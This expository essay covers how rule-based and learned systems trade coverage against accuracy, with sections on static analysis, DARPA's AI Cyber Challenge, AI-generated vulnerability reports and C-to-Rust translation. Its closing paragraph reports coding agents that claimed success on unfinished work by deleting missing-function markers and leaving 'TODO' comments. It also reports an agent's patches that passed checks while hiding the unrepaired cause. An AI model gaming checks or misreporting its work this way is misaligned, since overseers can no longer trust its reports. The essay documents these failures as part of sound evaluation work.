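# Coverage and accuracy in automating safety-relevant tasks: deterministic and machine-learning systems

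## Doing more of a task or doing it without error

When a task consists of judging individual cases, engineers can automate all or part of it by writing explicit rules or by training a model on examples. The rules settle some cases correctly and leave the rest undecided, while the model answers nearly every case but gets some wrong.

A company can automate invoice approval with a rule that approves any invoice matching its purchase order to the cent and leaves the rest to a clerk. A model trained on past decisions will also produce an answer for an invoice with a smudged total, but now and then the answer will be wrong. Errors on invoices mostly cost money. In medicine, transport and computer security, an error can injure someone or let an intruder in, so people need to know what evidence would justify relying on a learned model at all.

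A *deterministic system* is software that follows explicit rules or proofs, so someone can argue that it is correct on every input within its scope. A *statistical system* is trained on data, and its correctness is a rate measured on a sample of cases. The word "deterministic" can mislead because many trained models also give the same output every time for the same input. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared models that choose among declared options so that a program can act on the choice, and the openly available ones returned identical probabilities when a request was repeated. Those models are still statistical systems, because nobody wrote down the rule they follow and nobody can check it.

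Both deterministic and machine-learning systems may leave some cases unhandled. *Coverage* is the share of cases a system handles itself, and *abstention* is its decision to pass a case on. The *remainder* is everything it does not handle, which goes to people, to another system or sometimes to nobody. *Selective accuracy* is the share of handled cases that the system gets right, and *selective risk* is the share it gets wrong. If a system receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 98%.

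El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) defined these quantities mathematically in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, and later work such as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) has kept their definitions. Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f(x) is the answer for case x and g(x) is the probability of accepting that answer. Coverage is the average of g over all cases, E[g(X)]. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)·g(X)] / E[g(X)], where the loss ℓ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

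Software testers use "coverage" for the share of a program's code that their tests execute, and statisticians use it for how often a prediction interval contains the true value. Neither meaning is closely related to the one above. For example, a program can have full test coverage and still leave most of its cases to a clerk.

### Where rules stop

Programmers can automate a task with deterministic code only if they can write the rules for it. SE-ML's *Separate Deterministic and Probabilistic Concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends such code where a known procedure computes the output exactly and where programmers can fully specify correctness, as in currency conversion. For many tasks, nobody has managed to produce a *specification*, a written statement of what counts as correct. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024)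 gives the example of finding a person in a camera image. A programmer could begin with a head above two shoulders, but people crouch, carry umbrellas and stand behind parked cars, and each exception calls for another rule with exceptions of its own. Training a model instead requires only pictures in which someone has marked the people, but there is then no complete specification to check the finished model against.

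A trained model also doesn't abstain by default when an input falls outside its task. The purchase-order rule does nothing when given a handwritten letter, but a classifier scores each of its options and returns the highest-scoring one, whatever the input. Its builders therefore have to add abstention, commonly as a threshold on the score. Such thresholds can let through inputs that fit none of the options. Rafe and Das tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on requests to a virtual assistant with 150 possible intents, mixed with requests that fitted none of them. At a threshold that kept errors on the genuine requests near 5%, Jev still accepted 31% of the requests that fitted no intent.

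Safety engineers narrow the task by defining an *operating domain*, the conditions under which a system may work, and designing only for those conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a difference in philosophy described by George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject: safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that generalises across all environments.

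How many tasks rules and proofs can cover also depends on the labor needed to write them, which is falling. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software together with machine-checked proofs about it. For one component, a method of exchanging encryption keys called FrodoKEM, about six hours of human supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls the single comparison illustrative. If the saving holds up even partly, deterministic methods will become practical for some software that previously took too much work to prove. Making proofs easier to write does not help, though, when people cannot specify what the software must recognize, such as what a pedestrian looks like.

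### What "without error" means

A deterministic system is fully accurate only relative to its specification, which can be wrong or incomplete. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations in Philipp's collection, but the software still contained defects. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's encoding routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs established that the routine would never overflow or read outside its memory. Only tests with known correct answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. In a program for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys. No one had specified their order as a property to prove, and the defect was found when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent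 implementation.

So explicit rules tend to be error-free and learned models tend to make some errors, but there are exceptions on both sides. A keyword filter for spam consists of explicit rules and misjudges mail every day. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that a learned classifier can, under strict conditions, make no errors on the cases it accepts. They assume that the training labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule is in a known set of candidate rules. The learning procedure keeps every candidate that agrees with all the training examples, and the classifier answers only where all the remaining candidates agree. Since the true rule is one of them, a unanimous answer has to be right.

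With a finite set of candidates, this method also guarantees coverage, with a bound on the share of rejected cases that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no coverage guarantee holds in general for an infinite set, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points, because on some distributions of cases a learner that must never err has to reject everything. They found guarantees for better-behaved distributions, so zero-error learning is sometimes possible, but a developer cannot count on it for an arbitrary task.

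### Counting errors over the whole task

Whether partial coverage is good or bad depends on what happens to the remainder. Write c for coverage, r(machine) for the machine's error rate on the cases it handles, and r(people) for people's error rate on the rest. Over the whole task,

total error = c·r(machine) + (1 − c)·r(people).

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls this combined rate the "system error". Suppose people working alone on 10,000 cases get 2% of them wrong, for 200 errors. If rules handle 30% of the cases without a mistake, people handle the other 7,000 and make 140 errors. If a model handles 95% of the cases at 97% accuracy, it makes 285 errors and people make 10 on the remaining 500, for 295 in all. If its builders restrict the same model to the 60% of cases where its confidence is highest, and its accuracy on those is 99.5%, it makes 30 errors and people make 80, for 110 in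 all.

| Who handles the 10,000 cases | Errors if people err on 2% | Errors if people err on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 200 | 500 |
| Rules on 30%, people on the rest | 140 | 350 |
| Model on 95%, people on the rest | 295 | 310 |
| Model on its surest 60%, people on the rest | 110 | 230 |

If people err on 2% of cases, applying the model to 95% of cases is worse than not automating at all, but if they err on 5%, the model at that coverage beats the rules. The model and the rules break even at a human error rate of about 4.4%. The model is the same in both columns, so its accuracy alone does not determine whether deploying it would help.

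The restricted model does best in both columns because of the 3,500 cases it hands to people. The unrestricted model makes 255 of its 285 errors on those cases, an error rate of 7.3%, although its overall accuracy is 97%. People who err on 2% or 5% of cases should handle those 3,500 instead. Person and machine should be compared on each case, and *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states that the optimal rule is to hand a case over when the person is more likely to be right about it than the model's best answer is.

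Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, measured the effect on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors read for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and an algorithm alone 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the rate to roughly 3.5%, although the averages alone would have favored giving the algorithm every image. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more errors than its average on a small group of others. The division also freed doctors' time, so more of them could look at each remaining image. This lowered r(people), which the formula treats as fixed.

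### What the formula leaves out

The worked example assumes that people err equally often on every case. But the cases that are easy for the model are often easy for people too, so the remainder is harder than the task as a whole. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that where a model is unsure, people may be just as inaccurate. Suppose people make 200 errors on the 10,000 cases, with 20 among the 6,000 where the model is most sure and 180 among the other 4,000. The restricted model makes 30 errors on the 6,000, and people still make 180 on the rest. The total of 210 is slightly worse than the 200 errors people make without automation. An estimate of r(people) is therefore useful here only if it comes from the remainder.

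The formula also assumes that someone is available to handle the cases a system passes on. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied applications that build learned decisions into their program logic. It found that some developers knew of a security weakness but still withheld a stricter safeguard, in some cases because the work ran unattended and mandatory human approval would have halted it, with nobody there to handle the cases passed on.

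Errors also differ in the harm they do. A *miss*, in which a system reports a real problem as absent, may lead to a patient's death, while a *false alarm*, in which it reports a problem that doesn't exist, may lead only to a second appointment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) therefore defines risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for AI agents because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average.

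One remedy, used by Raghu and colleagues, is to multiply the machine's errors by a factor λ in settings where people regard them as worse than human errors. In the example where people err in 2% of cases, the restricted model and the rules tie at λ = 2, with 140 weighted errors each. If a machine's error is considered more than twice as bad as a person's, the rules are the better choice, even though they leave people 3,000 more cases to handle.

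An error rate of 0.5% applies only to the inputs that arise in ordinary use. An attacker who can choose the inputs will look for ones that cause errors and send only those. These inputs can look normal. The National Academies report shows a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labels an ostrich after changes too small for the eye to notice.

### A proof about every input and a rate on a sample

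An attacker cannot find an input that causes an error if the system is correct on every input the attacker can send, and a proof can establish that it is. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove that the code shipped with the programming language Rust has no memory errors. It explains that testing can show the absence of bugs only on the inputs tested, while verification can show it for all inputs within scope. The effort found no new memory vulnerabilities, so its main product was the guarantee that verification provides.

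Even within their scope, the proofs in the security software depend on assumptions that Philipp lists, including that the specification matches the published standard and that the compiler translates the program faithfully. The proofs do not cover secrets that leak through the time a computation takes, and Philipp could only test for these leaks.

A measured rate has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a finite sample. If a system makes no errors on 1,000 randomly drawn test cases, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. The National Academies report contrasts the 5% error that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard set of test images, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers achieve for critical subsystems. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion cases without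 a failure.

Stronger statistical guarantees also reduce coverage. Rafe and Das set Jev's threshold on one batch of virtual-assistant requests and applied it to others. The model accepted 93% of these with an error rate of 4.9%, but the upper bound on that rate was 6.6%. When they required a guarantee, at 90% confidence, that the error rate would be at most 5%, coverage fell to 53%. With the same guarantee, coverage was 8% on a set of workflow decisions that included invoice processing.

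Even then, the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as those Rafe and Das used to set the threshold. It is no longer justified under *distribution shift*, when the cases a system handles in use differ from those on which developers tested it. The mismatch can begin before testing, with the training data. Frueh reports that Thomas Dietterich, another member of the National Academies committee, warned that these data are often a by-product of ordinary business and have little connection to the setting where the system will be used.

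In many industries, engineers assemble their evidence into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. For a deterministic system, they have to show that the specification captures what people need and that the proof's assumptions hold in the installed machine. For a statistical system, they have to show that the test sample was large enough and representative of the operating domain, and that someone will notice when conditions change.

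## Finding dangerous errors in software

A program can run for years with an error that only one unlucky combination of inputs will trigger. IEEE CSS (2019), the control-systems society of the engineering body IEEE, reports that an arithmetic overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for its storage space, led to the destruction of the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight. Almost any addition, division or array access could cause a similar error, so looking for such errors means judging whether each of many thousands of operations is safe. Every tool that does this misses some real errors, raises some false alarms or works on only some programs, though its designers can choose which of these failings to accept.

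### Computing with ranges

Testers run a program on some of its possible inputs. *Static analysis* examines the code without running it. One form, *abstract interpretation*, covers all the inputs at once by computing with sets of possible values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1977.

Suppose a sensor supplies a whole number x from 0 to 10, and the program computes y = x + 1 and then 100 / y. The analyzer starts with the range [0, 10] for x and derives the range [1, 11] for y. Zero is outside that range, so the division is safe for every input. If the program divided by x instead, the analyzer would raise an alarm, because [0, 10] contains zero.

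The computed range must contain every value that can occur, but it may contain others. Suppose a program sets x to −1 when a switch is off and to 1 when it is on. Where the two branches rejoin, the smallest range that holds both values is [−1, 1]. This range contains zero, so the analyzer raises an alarm on 1 / x, although x is never zero. Loops add more imprecision. A variable's range may grow on each pass, so the analyzer makes sure it finishes by jumping to a wider range that further passes cannot exceed. This step, known as *widening*, often adds values that never occur.

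An analyzer is *sound* for a class of errors if it reports every error of that class. Let R be the set of states the program can reach and A the set the analyzer computes. Soundness requires R ⊆ A. If A contains no error state, neither does R, so an empty list of alarms proves that the program has no errors of that class. If A contains an error state, someone has to check whether the program can reach it.

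Engineers have to investigate every alarm, because an unresolved one may hide others. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, gives the example of a program that computes 1 / x on two successive lines, with x between 0 and 10. The analyzer warns only about the first line. It treats a division by zero as the end of the run, so it analyzes the second line with x between 1 and 10 and finds no error there.

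### Why every analyzer has a weakness

Researchers can refine the ranges to remove particular false alarms, but they cannot remove all false alarms for all programs without missing errors. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

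No tool can always tell correctly whether a program will ever divide by zero. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that contains no divisions finishes or runs forever, because adding the line 1 / 0 to the end of P makes a program that divides by zero exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell whether every such P finishes.

A tool can catch every division by zero in any program by flagging every division, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, but either tool would be useless. A tool that reports every error without false alarms must either be limited to a restricted set of programs or sometimes fail to give an answer, which is a form of abstention.

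### Fitting Astrée to Airbus's programs

Astrée is a sound analyzer that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001 for one such restricted set of programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes these programs. Engineers specify a control system as a block diagram, and another program turns most of the diagram into C code. The code repeats a single loop in which it reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. It never requests extra memory while running, and it uses pointers, a frequent source of errors in C, in only one simple way.

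The researchers started with a program of this kind that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat practically every alarm as false. They traced sample alarms to where the analysis had lost precision, fixed the cause and reran the analyzer. One fix often removed dozens of alarms.

Tracking only each variable's range of values was not precise enough. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program that sets B to true when X is zero and later divides by X only if B is false. The division is safe, but separate ranges for B and X do not record the connection between them. The researchers added a structure that does, along with others that track the sum or difference of two variables and the output of digital filters. On a program of 132,000 lines, these refinements cut false alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. The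 effort was worthwhile because each alarm takes so long to resolve by hand that, by Blanchet and colleagues' estimate, a 5% false-alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. For the A380, the analysis took 14 hours and raised no false alarms, according to IEEE CSS. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* also reports no false alarms on a fly-by-wire program of 380,000 lines.

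Delmas and Souyris, engineers at Airbus, describe in *Astrée* how they reached zero alarms on another program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms. One frequently used routine made the computed ranges grow sharply, in one place by a factor of 200, and no available setting helped. Airbus sent a small extract to Astrée's developers, who added an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained. Many of these came from a function that divides by the difference between neighboring entries in a table. Those entries were never equal, but the analysis did not preserve which ones were neighbors. Analyzing each table position separately left 11 alarms.

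One of the 11 alarms was a real error. The program divided by the sum of two hardware registers. It tested the registers first, but their values could change before the division. Delmas and Souyris, who stress that they were not experts in program analysis, eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

A result of zero alarms proves only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero and accesses outside an array. Blanchet and colleagues chose these because the rules of C already define them, so nobody had to write a separate specification. The proof does not show that the aircraft responds correctly to its pilot, and it depends on the input ranges that engineers supply.

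Coverage is also narrow. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) notes that Astrée accepts many C programs but cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently. Delmas and Souyris encountered this problem with a program that reformats data on board. The program looked up blocks of entries in a table. A block could start as late as position 1,117 and be as long as 342 entries, so Astrée computed a range that allowed positions up to 1,458 and raised an alarm. But blocks that started late were short, and the program never went past position 1,118. The engineers could not remove this false alarm until the developers changed Astrée again.

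### Giving up soundness

Coverity, which began selling a bug finder in 2002, wanted to check whatever code its customers had. Its developers described the experience in 2010 in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. Their tool looks for violations of programming rules, such as a path through the code that acquires a lock and never releases it. They deliberately made the tool unsound by having it skip constructs that cause many false alarms or are hard to analyze, sometimes including whole functions or files. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it for more than a billion lines of code.

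Customers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. They also dismissed complicated but real errors as false, which lowered their trust further. If the first three or so reports were false, they tended to give up on the tool. The developers therefore aimed for less than 20% false reports from established checks, and usually chose fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

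When a programmer misunderstands an error report, the effect is much the same as a false alarm. One Coverity customer insisted that the C standard permits writing one element past the end of an array, which it does not. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time because many users could not follow the explanations, although the errors were not especially hard to find.

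Customers complained less about missed errors because they rarely saw them. A defect in an early research version made the analysis ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. At one company, programmers had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600. Their manager was furious and asked how the tool had missed the others the first time.

### When errors are rare

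Coverity's 30% is the share of *reports* that are false. Astrée's developers usually count false alarms as a share of the *operations* in the program, and a rate that sounds excellent by that measure can be terrible by Coverity's. Let p be the share of operations that contain an error, s the share of those errors that the tool reports, and f the share of correct operations that it flags by mistake. Then

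share of reports that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

Take a program with 100,000 operations and a tool that reports 90% of the errors and flags 1% of the correct operations.

| Operations with errors | Real errors reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If only ten operations contain errors, a programmer has to read more than 100 reports to find each real error. To stay below Coverity's limit of 30% false reports, the tool could raise at most three false alarms on the 99,990 correct operations, a rate of 0.003%.

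Once programmers have fixed the errors a tool found, the remaining errors are rarer, and new reports are less likely to be real. Coverity reduced the work of rechecking reports by storing people's verdicts and reusing them when the same report came up in a later run. Stored verdicts do not help with code nobody has checked before, or with a new tool.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Language models can suggest possible errors in almost any code, but their suggestions can be false. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested systems built around them in its AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the final, held in August 2025. Seven teams, selected from 42, each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on challenges built from open-source C and Java programs. The scored challenges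 contained 63 planted flaws. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, modeled on past flaws, so that the language models could not have memorized them in training.

To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail, and the organizers ran the program on that input. A working patch earned up to six points, compared with two for the input. Wrong submissions lowered a team's score, but only slightly at first. A team that was right half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its points for that challenge, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

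DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. The 86% includes every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, so a user of just one should expect a lower rate. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task.

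Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model, using only ordinary *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models, which can infer from the code what format an input must have and which conditions it must meet.

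### What a crash proves

If a program crashes on an input, it contains an error, even if the model that suggested the input is unreliable. Running the program to see whether it crashes is a deterministic check that needs no human judgment. Proof checkers, covered in the next section, do a similar job for code that models write. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, this check eliminates all 1,000 false alarms but the tool can produce a crash for only six of the nine real errors. A programmer would then receive six reports, all of them real, and four of the ten errors would go unreported.

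A side task in the competition measured this trade-off. The organizers asked the systems to judge 13 reports from static analyzers, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it matched a crash the system had already produced. It judged one report and got it right. Another team, Fuzzing Brain, relied mainly on crashes and was right on all seven reports it judged. Two teams that let a language model decide, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, were right on 10 and 9 of the 13. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, also used crashes but matched two of the invalid reports to real crashes caused by other flaws. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the teams, but they show how relying on crashes reduces coverage.

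The check can also discard real findings. One planted flaw made its program crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid evidence. The organizers ran inputs 100 times by default. Another flaw was visible only to a particular error detector. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. In one program, five separate flaws in the same function looked so alike that some systems merged them into one.

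Patches are harder to check than flaws. One failing input proves that an error exists, but a patch has to work on every input without breaking anything else. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, inputs that triggered the planted flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found 20 of them wrong (38%). For a simpler agent, 26 of 57 were wrong (46%). One typical bad patch put a fixed limit on an endless loop without repairing its cause, and another stopped a crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of images. For the two highest-scoring teams, about 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. These agents used 2025 models, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but rerunning the input that caused the crash would still not reveal the mistakes they do make.

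### Reports that people have to read

Outside a competition, a program's maintainers have to deal with the reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a report, written by a language model, about a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Such reports took so much time to refute that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on February 1, 2026.

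Stenberg's *ignore the slop*, published in October 2026, describes invented reports as practically gone since the spring. Reports now often came with an input or script that reproduced the problem, and most were accurate. The workload did not fall, because an accurate report takes hours to days to assess, longer than nonsense. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* mentions about ten new reports a day.

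*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the most detailed count. On November 5, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of the lowest severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

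The scanner's accuracy therefore depends on whether its task is specified as finding defects or finding vulnerabilities. Of the 45 cases, 41 (91%) were defects, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. A crash does not prove that a defect is a vulnerability, because maintainers still have to decide whether an attacker could use the defect to do harm. There is no complete written rule for that decision. Curl had also recently raised its bar for the lowest severity, which partly explains the low figure for vulnerabilities. Stenberg adds that human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

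The same flood has reached the Linux kernel, the roughly 40 million lines of code at the core of the operating system. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports OpenAI's claim that its model found nearly 1000 security issues in the kernel and wrote patches for them. Even so, maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, saw signs in November that the flood might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

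The curl and Linux kernel projects have both given up some secrecy to cope. Maintainers traditionally keep a vulnerability private until they have fixed it. Since October 26, curl has handled vulnerabilities in public at all but the two highest severity levels, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The kernel developers now also publicly fix flaws found with AI, but they leave exploit details out of the published change, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*.

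Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these tools miss, but results from curl show that one tool can find vulnerabilities that others missed. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a single vulnerability there. Other researchers then sent in many more reports, and one later release had 18 catalogued vulnerabilities, the most in curl's history, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing tool. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system found six more within days. AISLE has a commercial interest in this result, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that its engineers have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person.

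An empty list from Astrée proves that a program has no run-time errors, provided its assumptions hold. The empty lists for curl showed only that two searches had found nothing, so an attacker with a different tool could still have found those six vulnerabilities.

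## Translating C programs into Rust

C, the language of curl and most of the Linux kernel, requires programmers to manage memory themselves. A mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data the program should have protected. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows to memory errors in C or C++.

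Wallach's example is a program that reserves eight bytes for a password and keeps a flag nearby to record whether the password was right. It copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A long enough entry overwrites the flag, and the program prints "Welcome!" to someone who does not know the password.

Rust prevents this. An array in Rust carries its length, and a program that tries to write past the end stops instead of overwriting other data. The Rust compiler also tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, and rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass some of these checks by marking code *unsafe*, for example to call C functions. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* explains that a program is memory-safe if it compiles and neither it nor its dependencies contain unsafe code.

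Much important software is still written in older languages. IT Brew's *DARPA wants automation to cut costs of rewriting legacy C code* (2024) cites a report that found memory-unsafe code in 52% of 172 critical open-source projects. Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR program, quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or about $1,000 a line. Six TRACTOR teams have been working since June 2025 to automate the rewriting. The goal, according to DARPA's *translating all c to rust*, is code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce.

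The Rust compiler checks memory safety in the same way whether a person, a rule-based tool or a language model wrote the code. It does not check that the Rust program does what the C program did, so a translator needs other evidence for that.

### Translating by rule

C2Rust converts C to Rust by fixed rules. It accepts a large part of C because it keeps the way C works, including unchecked *pointers* (variables that hold memory addresses), and marks the result unsafe. In another of Wallach's examples, a C program that greets the user by name in one statement becomes more than 30 lines of Rust. Like the original, the translation crashes if the user gives no name. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 24 larger programs, C2Rust left an average of 69.6% of lines unsafe, so most of Rust's security benefit was lost.

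C2Rust's fixed rules do not guarantee correct translations either. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) point out in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* that no existing C-to-Rust translator has been formally verified. In Farrukh and colleagues' evaluation, C2Rust's output compiled for 15 of the 24 programs and passed the tests for five. Part of this shortfall may be because the tests require safe Rust interfaces, which C2Rust is not designed to produce.

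In *Compiling C to Safe Rust, Formalized*, Fromherz and Protzenko (2024) chose to translate only part of C and never produce unsafe code. Pointers cause most of the difficulty. A C programmer may divide an array of 32 entries into four blocks by keeping pointers to positions 0, 8, 16 and 24. Rust lets only one part of a program change a piece of memory at a time, so its compiler would reject four such pointers into a mutable array.

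The translator therefore uses a Rust operation that splits an array in two at a given position. It records the splits in a tree so that it can locate any position of the original array in the resulting pieces. For example, after a split at position 16, position 24 of the original array is position 8 of the right-hand piece. The method assumes that the programmer's blocks do not overlap. If they do, the translator reports an error where it can detect the overlap, and otherwise the Rust program stops when it reaches past the end of a block.

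The tool, which Fromherz and Protzenko later named Scylla, rejects C code that uses *goto*, changes the same data through two different pointers, treats a series of 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, or contains instructions specific to one kind of processor. The programmer has to rewrite that code or leave it in C.

Programs that compute on arrays fit these limits best. Fromherz and Protzenko translated HACL\*, a cryptographic library of 80,000 lines, without unsafe code. They later translated SHA-3 code from Microsoft's SymCrypt library, a 4,700-line parser for the CBOR data format, and most of Microsoft's implementation of FrodoKEM, the key-exchange method from Philipp's experiment. In the compression program bzip2, they could translate the compression code, about a third of the source, but not the decompression code, in which a *switch* statement jumps into the middle of a loop. They had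 to edit 5.5% of the lines in FrodoKEM and 3.5% in bzip2's compression files. While translating, they also found errors in the C code of both programs and reported them to the maintainers.

The word "formalized" in the title of Fromherz and Protzenko's paper refers to their translation rules, which they wrote out formally on paper. They have not proved that the translation preserves a program's meaning. The Rust compiler guarantees that the output is memory-safe, but the evidence that it behaves like the original consists of the rules, which people can read, and the tests that the translated programs passed.

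### Translating with language models

Language models can translate code that nobody has written rules for. When Wallach gave the password program to Google's Gemini, it renamed the buffer "password" and produced a short, safe Rust version that exits if the user supplies no password. But models make mistakes. Fromherz and Protzenko cite an earlier study in which 61% of GPT-4's translations compiled and gave the expected result, compared with 95% of C2Rust's.

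*C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It runs C2Rust on the whole program, has a language model rewrite the resulting unsafe Rust piece by piece, and reruns the program's tests after each piece.

Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *CRUST-Bench* to measure how well models translate whole projects. They collected 100 C projects, averaging 958 lines, and wrote tests and a safe Rust interface for each. The interface lists the functions and data types the translation must have. A translation succeeds if it fits the interface, compiles and passes every test. In April 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded on 15 projects at its first attempt and on 37 after three rounds of repair, in which it saw the compiler's errors and the tests it had failed.

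A year later, Farrukh and colleagues selected 24 of the CRUST-Bench projects, nearly all longer than 1,000 lines, to test their system, ORBIT. Its translations passed the tests for 22 projects (92%), compared with six for the original CRUST-Bench method. About 0.1% of the lines in ORBIT's translations were unsafe. ORBIT translates one function at a time, starting with those that other functions depend on, and compiles the project after each one.

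ORBIT also uses ordinary code to check what its agents have done, because agents sometimes reported success on unfinished work. A coding agent working alone produced projects that compiled and passed their tests, but it had translated only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some agents deleted the marker for a missing function and left a "TODO" comment in its place, so ORBIT now searches each function for both the marker and "TODO" comments.

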